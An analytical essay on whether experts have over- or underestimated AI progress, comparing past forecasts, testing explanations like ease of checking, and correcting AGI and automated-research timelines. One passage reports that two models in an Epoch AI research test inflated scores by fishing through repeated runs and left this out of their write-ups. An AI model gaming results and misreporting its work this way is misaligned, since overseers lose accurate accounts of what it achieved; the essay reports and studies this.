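The forecasters' risk estimates moved less. Their median probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was 0.3% before the results and 0.2% afterwards. In the earlier study, the median expert also put the risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, but said it would be 1.5% if AI matched the best virology team. AI had done so months before the second group gave its 0.3%. The groups and definitions differed, so the comparison is loose, but there is no sign of the fivefold increase the first group said this result would justify.

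## Whether the errors cluster, and why

In biology, forecasters underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it in the laboratory. This split could be chance or part of a pattern. The table compares the main cases. Its last four columns show whether a program can easily grade the work, what the work consists of, whether the forecast was about an ability or its practical effect, and whether it was about a gradual score or an all-or-nothing milestone.

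| Task and year | Forecast recorded as | Direction | Rough size | Checkable | Kind of work | Ability or effect | Score or milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion, 1997 | Date | Over | 30 years | Yes | Symbolic | Ability | Milestone |
| Go without a handicap, 2016 | Date | Under | 8 years | Yes | Symbolic | Ability | Milestone |
| Protein structures, 2020 | Date | Under | 2 years | Yes | Symbolic | Ability | Score |
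| Most Lyft rides driverless, due 2021 | Date | Over | More than 5 years | No | Physical | Effect | Score |
| Reading scans better than radiologists, due 2021 | Date | Over | At least 4 years | Partly | Images | Ability | Milestone |
| Folding laundry, due 2021 | Probabilities | Over | At least 4 years | No | Physical | Ability | Milestone |
| MATH, 2022 | Probabilities | Under | 38 points | Yes | Symbolic | Ability | Score |
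| MMLU, 2022 | Probabilities | Under | 10 points | Yes | Symbolic | Ability | Score |
| Resisting altered images, 2022 | Probabilities | Over | 4 points | Yes | Images | Ability | Score |
| 12 language and code tasks, by 2023 | Probabilities | Under | 3.2 expected, 6 met | Partly | Symbolic | Ability | Milestone |
| 7 games, by 2023 | Probabilities | Over | 3.3 expected, 1 met | Yes | Symbolic | Ability | Milestone |
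| Driverless taxis with free choice of stops, 2024 | Date | Under | 8 years | No | Physical | Effect | Milestone |
| Olympiad gold, 2025 | Probabilities | Under | 2.3% or 8.6% chance given | Partly | Symbolic | Ability | Milestone |
| Matching the best virology team, 2025 | Date | Under | At least 5 years | Yes | Symbolic | Ability | Milestone |
| Cybench, 2025 | Probabilities | Under | 20 points | Yes | Symbolic | Ability | Score |
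| OSWorld, 2025 | Probabilities | Under | 13 points | Yes | Symbolic | Ability | Score |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | Probabilities | Over | 7 points | Yes | Symbolic | Ability | Score |
| AI companies' revenue, 2025 | Probabilities | Under | Nearly a factor of 2 | No | Symbolic | Effect | Score |
| Programmers' time with AI, 2025 | Figure | Over | 38% saving expected, 19% loss measured | Partly | Symbolic | Effect | Score |
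| Beginners in a laboratory, 2025 | Figure | Over | 27% success expected, 5% measured | No | Physical | Effect | Score |
| A Millennium problem, 2026 | Probabilities | Under | About 28 years | Yes | Symbolic | Ability | Milestone |

Forecasts with probabilities are the best evidence. The table omits forecasts that were about right, such as Brundage's range for Atari scores, and forecasts that are still open, such as the expert panel's 7.3% for driverless rides in 2027. It also omits in-context learning, which nobody forecast. Some labels are debatable. Revenue, for example, counts as symbolic because the companies mainly sell text and code.

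### Testing the four divisions

The table has twelve underestimates and nine overestimates, which divide as follows.

| Division | Group | Underestimates | Overestimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable | Yes | 8 | 4 |
| | Partly | 2 | 2 |
| | No | 2 | 3 |
| Kind of work | Symbolic | 11 | 4 |
| | Images | 0 | 2 |
| | Physical | 1 | 3 |
| Ability or effect | Ability | 10 | 6 |
| | Practical effect | 2 | 3 |
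| Score or milestone | Score | 6 | 5 |
| | Milestone | 6 | 4 |

Checkable tasks have twice as many underestimates as overestimates, but that is weak evidence that the errors cluster. Randomly shuffling the directions of error among the 21 rows would give the twelve checkable tasks at least eight underestimates about 28% of the time. Experts expected too much progress on the games in the 2016 survey, the altered images and SWE-bench, all of which are checkable.

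SWE-bench is a weaker counterexample than it first appeared. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, effectively saturating the benchmark. Clark wrote this in early May 2026, so the forecast of 88% for the end of 2025 was at most about four months early. Scores also could not have exceeded that forecast by much, because faulty questions usually keep the best scores below 100%. Clark notes, for example, that about 6% of the labels in one image benchmark are wrong or ambiguous.

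The kind of work divides the cases much better. Eleven of the fifteen errors on symbolic tasks are underestimates, compared with one of the other six. If the underestimates were shuffled at random among all the cases, symbolic tasks would get eleven or more only about 3% of the time. But this is one of four divisions tested, and if the tests were independent, the probability that at least one would look this good by luck is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%. The one underestimate on a physical task is Brooks's forecast that driverless taxis would not let passengers choose their stops before 2032. Chess and the programmers' working time are exceptions among the symbolic tasks.

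Forecasts of practical effects lean slightly towards overestimates, but there are only five of them, and the revenue forecast was far too low. Two of the five were about experiments that measured what AI contributed, whereas revenue measures what customers were willing to pay.

Forecast errors on benchmark scores and on milestones hardly differ in direction. The milestone errors look larger, but people forecast milestones decades ahead and scores only a year or so ahead, so the milestone forecasts could miss by more years. The worst milestone errors were 28 and 30 years, while the miss on MATH amounted to about three years of expected progress.

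### What survives selection

Many of these cases are well known because they were surprising, so the table exaggerates how often experts miss. Sets of questions fixed in advance are a better test of whether experts tend to expect progress too early or too late, and the larger sets show no overall bias either way. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* counted ten tasks met, when the experts had expected about nine. The 69 resolved questions in the Metaculus tournament also showed no overall bias.

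The errors still differ by subject. In the survey, language and code capabilities arrived earlier than forecast and games later, while Metaculus forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. The first year of Steinhardt's contest and AI Digest's survey together add nine benchmark results, seven of them above the median forecast. Nine fair coin tosses would give at least seven heads about 9% of the time, and two of the seven results were only slightly above the median. The evidence therefore supports some underestimation of benchmark scores, but not a general tendency to underestimate AI.

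### Errors with a shared cause

Apart from the survey's group of tasks, eight of the underestimates since 2022 involve language models: MATH, MMLU, the olympiad, virology, Cybench, OSWorld, revenue and the Millennium problem. These underestimates weren't independent, and several overestimates fell in the same years, so the chance of seeing them can't be calculated as if they were eight heads in a row from a fair coin, which would be 1 in 256.

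Six of the eight came after September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, and finds that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Anyone who extrapolated the slower trend would have underestimated progress on many different tasks for the same reason.

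Statisticians have a rough way to discount for this. If each pair of n errors has a correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With eight errors and a correlation of 0.25, that is about three, and three coin tosses all come up heads one time in eight. Nobody has measured the correlation, but three is a reasonable guess here. Better training on mathematics lifted MATH, more training text lifted MMLU, and reasoning models contributed to most of the rest.

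AI Digest's respondents already knew about reasoning models, since the first ones had appeared before they answered, but they still underestimated progress on Cybench and overestimated it on SWE-bench. Outdated data also contributed to the errors. Forecasters started from old figures for Cybench, revenue and probably virology, and an old figure for a rising quantity is nearly always too low.

### Moravec's paradox

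The oldest explanation for the difference between symbolic and physical tasks comes from robotics. In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to computers that ran reasoning programs. In his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec calls the result a shock. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year university students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. He estimated that the average computer of his day was a million times better than people at arithmetic, about equal at chess or proving theorems, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

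Moravec's paradox dates from 1988, when, according to the encyclopedia article *Moravec's paradox*, Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky similarly argued that the hardest skills to copy are those people use without being aware of them. But in 1983 Allen Newell, who had helped make the 1957 chess forecast, had already called it a myth that higher reasoning was relatively easy to automate and that abilities people share with animals, such as recognition, were very difficult.

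Moravec's paradox is about which tasks are difficult for machines, so it explains a forecasting error only if the forecaster didn't allow for it. Such a forecaster would overestimate progress on physical tasks and underestimate it on reasoning. The forecasts about driverless cars and laundry fit this pattern. The chess forecast doesn't, because Simon and Newell expected far too much of a program that only had to reason. Brooks, who helped develop the idea behind the paradox, is a different kind of counterexample because he underestimated progress on a physical task. His forecast about where driverless taxis could stop was eight years too pessimistic.

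In the laboratory trial, people did all the handling and AI had to supply useful advice. The difficulty of building robots therefore can't explain that overestimate, although the trial looks like a case of Moravec's paradox.

### Cheap checking

Another explanation is that AI improves fastest where developers can easily check whether an attempt has worked. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. With a perfect checker, developers can run the model 500 times and keep the attempts that pass. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%, and developers can then train the model on the successful attempts.

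An unreliable checker spoils this. If a model is right with probability p and the checker accepts every right answer but also a fraction f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If p is 1% and the checker accepts one wrong answer in a thousand, 91% of the accepted answers are right. If it accepts one wrong answer in ten, only 9% are right, and training on the accepted answers would mostly reinforce mistakes.

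*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) found a similar problem in AI agents that try to improve themselves by rewriting their own prompts, skills or memories and keeping whatever scores higher. Across seven methods and six models, some of the proposed changes helped. But the scores were so noisy that choosing by score was no better than chance at separating helpful changes from harmful ones, and the errors built up from round to round.

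If forecasters ignore how much automatic checking helps, they should underestimate progress on tasks that a program can check. Go and formal proofs fit this explanation well. The olympiad proofs of 2025 fit it less well, since the models wrote them in English, which is harder for a program to check. Forecasters made the opposite error on the games in the 2016 survey, where they overestimated progress. AI revenue also fits poorly, because it rose faster than expected even though no program can check most office work.

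### Inventing a training method

AI research is a useful test because some parts of it are much easier to check than others. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether a model can make a discovery by itself. Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and asked them to invent a training method better than a strong existing one. It compared their results with SDPO, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for it to be in either model's training data, and neither model had internet access.

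On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Its method also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs. If scores vary at random with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average even if the method has no effect. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). It barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own reruns at all.

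The task had a numerical score, but attempts were still hard to check, because each trial of a training method takes many GPU-hours and gives a noisy result, whereas a program can mark a sum instantly. The result therefore fits the explanation based on ease of checking, although it involves only one invention. SDPO is also a demanding comparison, because people published it after it had worked, and nobody counted the human attempts that failed.

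Lack of ideas was only part of the difficulty. Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper during training still didn't match its result. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO.

The results in *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) are harder to reconcile with the explanation. The benchmark has 45 AI research tasks. In each, an agent gets a working solution to improve and up to 12 hours on a powerful chip. It can run a validation script as often as it likes, and a program scores the final result on a hidden test. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap between the starting solution and a perfect score. On pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

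A perfect score is often impossible, so a score of 29.7% may be better than it sounds. Still, all 45 tasks are scored automatically, and the models did much better in some areas than others. Yi and Gosai attribute many failures to stopping early, testing the wrong ideas and taking shortcuts.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives a more favourable picture by testing only the choice and interpretation of experiments. The model decides what to try on a given problem, and a separate agent writes the code. On eight tasks, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have stayed on trend, doubling every 14.6 months. A forecaster could therefore find the same progress surprising or expected, depending on which measure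 the question used.

Models can also speed up research a great deal without making discoveries alone. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on Anthropic. The report estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase.

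### Judging research proposals

Decisions about which research is worth doing are even harder to check, because years may pass before anyone knows whether a proposal was good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could make such decisions about AI safety research. They used Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that a researcher preferred.

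Fable 5 did best of the models, with 60% correct, while experienced researchers would get an estimated 77%. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so Fable 5's score is only just distinguishable from guessing, and the other models' scores are not. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5's score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning setting to 60% at the highest.

Part of the shortfall arose because the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, which the researchers had been instructed not to dwell on. Fable 5 got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, which is worse than guessing. A model that corrected this error could score much better without any deeper understanding of research.

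TASTE also shows how little there is to train on. Before discussion, researchers agreed with their colleagues' preferences only 53% of the time, so a developer who used these first opinions as a reward would be rewarding the model almost at random. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among researchers who felt strongly confident, and the benchmark keeps only pairs with a clear difference in score. The process took each researcher about ten minutes per proposal, and the result is still an opinion about whether the research would succeed.

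Models do far better on safety research when the result can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in other models, such as deception and flattery. Public benchmarks measure these faults, and each training run took about half an hour on one chip, so the agents could try an idea, see the score and try again. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help.

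The contrast with TASTE is what we would expect if ease of checking matters, but the two studies also differ in other ways. In one, an agent tries to improve a method through repeated trials, while in the other, a model chooses between two documents. A fairer comparison would vary only the quality of the feedback on the same task.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested agents on work closer to ordinary research. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers, whose authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

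Other studies disagree about which part of research judgement AI models are worst at. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with papers that researchers went on to publish. The models matched researchers on broad direction but fell far behind on the specific approach. However, agreement with later papers is an imperfect measure of quality, because a good idea may be one that nobody else had.

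AI judges are not yet a reliable replacement for human ones. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to the set-up can produce very different verdicts on the same question. If AI judges were reliable, developers could check results on almost any task with little human effort.

Nobody seems to have recorded forecasts for these tests, so they can't show whether experts over- or underestimated progress. They are evidence about what is difficult for AI, but explaining the errors also requires evidence about what experts expected.

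### When human difficulty misleads

People may also expect AI to find the same things difficult as they do. A forecaster who reasons this way will put a Millennium problem decades away and laundry only a few years away, as the survey respondents did. This explanation is broader than Moravec's paradox because it also covers differences between symbolic tasks. For example, GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers but couldn't reverse the letters of a word. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

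The opposite rule, that whatever is easy for people will stay hard for AI, has failed too. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. It was released in March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*), and every leading model the organisers tested at the launch scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard test and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves, according to Buntz (2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*).

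The organisers had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people, even in games it could solve. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra instead matched human efficiency. The organisers described their expectation in hindsight and gave no probability, so it is weaker evidence than the survey forecasts.

Within a single field, human difficulty is a much better guide. AI managed school mathematics before the olympiad and the olympiad before a Millennium problem, which matches how difficult people find them. METR's time horizon relies on the same regularity, since it ranks tasks by how long they take a person. The mistake is to apply the ranking across fields, for example by assuming that a machine that can prove a famous theorem can also fold a shirt.

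### Straight lines and growing effort

Some underestimates may come from extending a curve as a straight line, as Todd did with FrontierMath. The gap between the two is small after one doubling and large after several, so this mistake should matter much more in long forecasts than in short ones.

Mistaking exponential growth for linear growth explains less about the one-year forecasts, because forecasters can recognise exponential growth and still choose the wrong rate. AI Digest's respondents expected revenue to grow 3.4 times in a year, which suggests that they weren't assuming linear growth. The expert panel made the opposite error about driverless taxis, where it seems to have assumed growth that was too fast.

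A trend can also steepen because people start working harder on the task. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that AI companies are concentrating on research tasks with a measurable score, and notes that some data companies sell such tasks. If companies spend more on tasks they can measure, progress should speed up soon after a good benchmark appears and stay slow on tasks where nobody is competing. A lack of competition would explain why the games in the 2016 survey fell later than predicted, even though they are easy to score.

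Driverless cars are the clearest counterexample. They arrived late even though some of the world's largest companies worked on them for years. Companies also have strong reasons to improve pre-training, yet that is the area in which models did worst on RSI Bench. On SWE-bench, forecasters knew that companies were competing hard and overestimated the effect.

No single explanation covers every case in the table, but easy checking and new effort explain more together than either does alone. Only small groups, or hardly anyone, had worked on Go, protein structures and MATH before a rich company took them up, and in each case the company could score its attempts quickly. Olympiad mathematics and the Navier–Stokes problem are similar, although the olympiad proofs of 2025 needed human markers. The survey's games were easy to score but attracted little effort. Driverless cars attracted a lot of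 effort, but testing them was slow and expensive.

This combination is a hypothesis drawn from the same cases it explains, so its fit with them is weak evidence. The virology result does not fit it well, because o3 was a general model and no company is known to have made a special effort on that test. A better way to test the hypothesis would be to choose tasks that are easy to check and that few people have attempted, record forecasts for them now, and see whether AI exceeds those forecasts once a large developer starts working on them.

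## What the errors imply for AI safety timelines

Safety planners want to know when AI will be able to do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer networks unaided or taking over the research that improves AI. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, usually with a probability for each year. Nobody can yet score the timelines that matter most, because the events they forecast haven't happened. Past errors on benchmarks and milestones are among the few clues to how far to trust these timelines.

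### The argument for earlier dates

People who expect dangerous AI sooner than the forecasts suggest often point to the underestimates of recent years. Their argument has four premises:

1. Forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on tests and milestones.
2. Whatever caused those errors is still at work.
3. Forecasts of dangerous AI contain the same error.
4. Forecasters haven't already corrected for it.

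The record supports only part of the claim about past errors. Forecasters underestimated most benchmark scores and much of the progress in language, code and mathematics, but they overestimated progress on driverless cars and how much AI helped laboratory beginners.

It is also unclear whether the causes of these errors will persist. Many of the underestimates since 2022 share one cause, the arrival of reasoning models, which forecasters now know about. Another new method could lead them to underestimate progress again, but they can't use past breakthroughs to predict when the next one will come.

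Inferring danger from test results is the weakest step in the argument, because the tasks that matter most may be hard to check. A program can immediately verify whether an attempt to break into a computer worked, but it takes longer to find out whether a research plan was wise or whether an AI system could mislead its supervisors for months. If automating AI research depends mainly on judgement that is this hard to check, experts' underestimates of AI progress in mathematics are poor evidence about when it will happen. However, AI that handles only the checkable part of research could still speed up the rest.

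Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, raises a different objection. He argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he takes seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, a rapid cycle in which AI improves itself. His objection is strongest for effects that depend on millions of people changing how they work. It is weaker for misuse, since a criminal breaking into a network doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt the technology.

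Forecasters may also have already corrected for these errors. They missed badly on MATH in 2022 but did well the following year, and by late 2023 AI researchers had moved their date for human-level AI 13 years earlier. Subtracting more years could correct for the same errors twice. The right correction also depends on the forecaster. Todd found that superforecasters expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders, over the same 18 months, expected it to be slightly faster, so moving every timeline earlier would make some of them worse.

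### Short-run accuracy and long-term risk

The people who forecast AI progress best do not seem to share a distinct view about danger that others could adopt. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants in its 2022 tournament into four groups by their accuracy on the questions with known answers, then compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

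This is weak evidence that no link exists. Only 38 questions had known answers, many of them were unrelated to AI, and the best and worst groups of participants differed in accuracy by just 0.18 standard deviations. A real link would be hard to see in such data. The comparison also concerned the size of the risks, not when dangerous AI would arrive.

The tournament did include a question about dates. Experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, while superforecasters gave 1%. Experts had also given higher probabilities to all four of the AI results that surprised people, by a factor of 2.8 on (geometric) average. Suppose a reader trusted the two groups equally in 2022 and treats the four results as a single piece of evidence, since the same improvement in language models lay behind them all. The odds in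 favour of the experts are now 2.8 to 1, or 74%. Weighting the two forecasts accordingly gives

0.74 × 9% + 0.26 × 1% ≈ 7%

compared with 5% before. Even complete trust in the experts would give only 9%. A reader who wants to go higher needs some reason to think that both groups were too cautious.

### Predictable updating

Someone who has underestimated AI several times may expect to do so again. But if she thinks next year's evidence will, on average, move her date two years earlier, she already has a reason to move it two years earlier today. Her present probability for a claim H should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold after seeing whether some event E happens:

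P(H) = P(E) × P(H if E) + P(not E) × P(H if not E)

Paul Christiano's olympiad bet is a good test case, because he had said in advance that a gold medal, to which he gave an 8% chance, would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. To be consistent, he needed a probability x after no win such that

25% = 0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × x

which makes x about 23.7%. He should have expected a 92% chance of a slight fall and an 8% chance of a large rise.

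A good forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of her next change of mind, though people sometimes take this rule to mean that she can't. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this point in 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4. A person who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should expect to become more confident. The small chance of a large fall in her confidence balances the large chance of a small rise, so the average change she expects must be zero.

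A similar limit applies to surprises in the strict sense. A forecaster who expects progress to be surprisingly fast more often than surprisingly slow should shift her distributions toward faster progress now.

Carlsmith thinks people break these rules because distant technology doesn't feel real. In his example, someone is 80% sure that a future model will be frighteningly capable. She would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her probability today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%, but with no such model in front of her she may say 10%. Carlsmith made this kind of mistake himself when he published a 5% probability of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% probability that the relevant AI systems would exist by then. Together these imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the systems exist, and he realised he would be much more worried than that if he were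 looking at one.

The same check works for timelines. A researcher might give automated AI research by 2030 a 10% chance, while thinking that AI has a 40% chance of solving a Millennium problem first and that she would raise her 10% to 50% if it did. Her 10% is too low, because the other two estimates imply a probability of at least 0.4 × 50% = 20% today.

The rule also limits how often large changes of mind should happen. If a probability p has a chance q of rising to x times its present value, then q × x × p can't exceed p, so q is at most 1/x. A forecaster's probability should therefore have at most a 50% chance of doubling and at most a 10% chance of rising tenfold.

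Repeatedly revising a forecast in the same direction isn't always a mistake. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river that probably has a waterfall ahead. The passengers think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. They should be 80% confident that they will pass that spot without seeing a sign and raise their estimate of the risk to 10%. A jump to 50% would be much harder to justify.

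These rules apply to one person's beliefs. A survey's median can drift because different people answer each time. But if it drifts in one direction for years, that still suggests forecasters are reacting to news they could have allowed for.

### Correcting a timeline for past errors

The expert panel's forecast of AGI shows how much a correction depends on its assumptions. The panel defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the spring of 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. People are likely to quote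 2050 without its condition. Including the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century moves the 50% point to about 2057.

The three conditional dates are 13, 24 and 39 years after the survey. If AI has progressed 1.5 times as fast as forecasters expected, the median wait falls from 24 years to 24/1.5 = 16 years, which gives a date of 2042.

Suppose also that past ranges were too narrow, and that only 40% of outcomes fell between the quartiles, where half should have. On a bell curve, the middle 40% extends 0.52 standard deviations to each side and the middle 50% extends 0.67, so the range needs to be about 1.29 times as wide. Waiting times can't be negative, so it makes sense to widen the range in ratios:

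new quartile = new median × (old quartile / old median)^1.29

This gives quartiles of about 7 and 30 years.

If the faster pace applies only to checkable tasks, and these make up half the work, the median wait depends on whether the two halves can proceed at the same time. If developers must finish one half before starting the other, the median wait is 12/1.5 + 12 = 20 years. If both halves proceed at the same time and each would take 24 years at the original pace, the hard-to-check half still takes 24 years, so the median doesn't change.

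| Assumption | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel's own forecast | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| Faster on everything, wider range | 2033 | 2042 | 2056 |
| Faster on the checkable half, one half after the other, wider range | 2035 | 2046 | 2063 |
| Faster on the checkable half, both halves at once, wider range | 2037 | 2050 | 2071 |

The factor of 1.5 is only an illustration. On the 2016 survey's list of tasks, moving every date closer by that factor made the forecasts less accurate. The wider range is easier to defend, and it moves the 25% date two years earlier even when the median stays at 2050.

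### The expert panel changes its mind a little

The panel also forecasts how important AI will be in 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Electricity is at level 8, a technology of the century, and agriculture is at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the same people's answers from the summer of 2025 and nine months later. Both groups' averages rose slightly, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants moved by less than one level, while 15% moved up by at least one level and 11% moved down by at least one.

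Another of the panel's questions shows how easily readers can misunderstand such forecasts. The question, asked in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would then choose each description as the best match. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, and the organisers at first presented these figures as probabilities. Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A person who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" gives the same answer as a person who is 99% sure of it. The organisers accepted this and changed their wording.

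Critics also objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious, with AI completing about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. The question offered no option for less progress. One of the researchers replied that "best matching" covers anything slower, and that some people thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario. By late 2026 the scenario was also a poor match because it was too cautious in describing AI as rarely finding new solutions to difficult problems, yet looked optimistic in including household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers.

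### Later dates, then earlier ones

The forecasters behind AI 2027 have changed their dates in both directions.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | From automated coding to superintelligence | During 2027, in the scenario |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | 3 to 5 years later than in their earlier model |
| Early 2026 | AI worth more to a company than all its human software engineers | Daniel Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
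| August 2026 | AI researchers worth more than the best human team without AI | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | Likely in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down |

The milestones differ, so the table shows the direction of each change better than its size. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes the move to later dates largely to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress in 2025 ran at about two-thirds of the scenario's pace, which seemed to support the change.

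Then coding agents improved faster than the AI Futures Project expected. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast dates earlier again, and in August its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved them only slightly earlier. The large change came in November, after METR reported evidence on AI's effect on research before full automation. The group had previously lowered its estimate of that effect.

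Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was also wrong in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls finding the case for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, which might have meant models completing eight-hour tasks with 50% reliability by August. Progress was only somewhat faster than before, with the length of tasks models could complete doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 185 in 2024. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt then expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, which looks too low.

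### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

METR's staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing and staffing (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports the central result, that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

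The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Including models from all developers reduces it to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear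 answers, the kind on which forecasters have most often underestimated AI.

The AI 2027 forecasters calculate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), since 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their model. If METR's central estimate is right, this was a surprise in the strict sense, and one of the few about AI's effect on research rather than its test scores.

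But the outcome is itself uncertain. Suppose METR would report a figure like this half the time if the true speed-up were at least 1.7, and a tenth of the time if it were smaller. Someone who fully trusted the 4% should then put the chance of a speed-up that large at

(0.04 × 0.5) / (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.1) ≈ 17%

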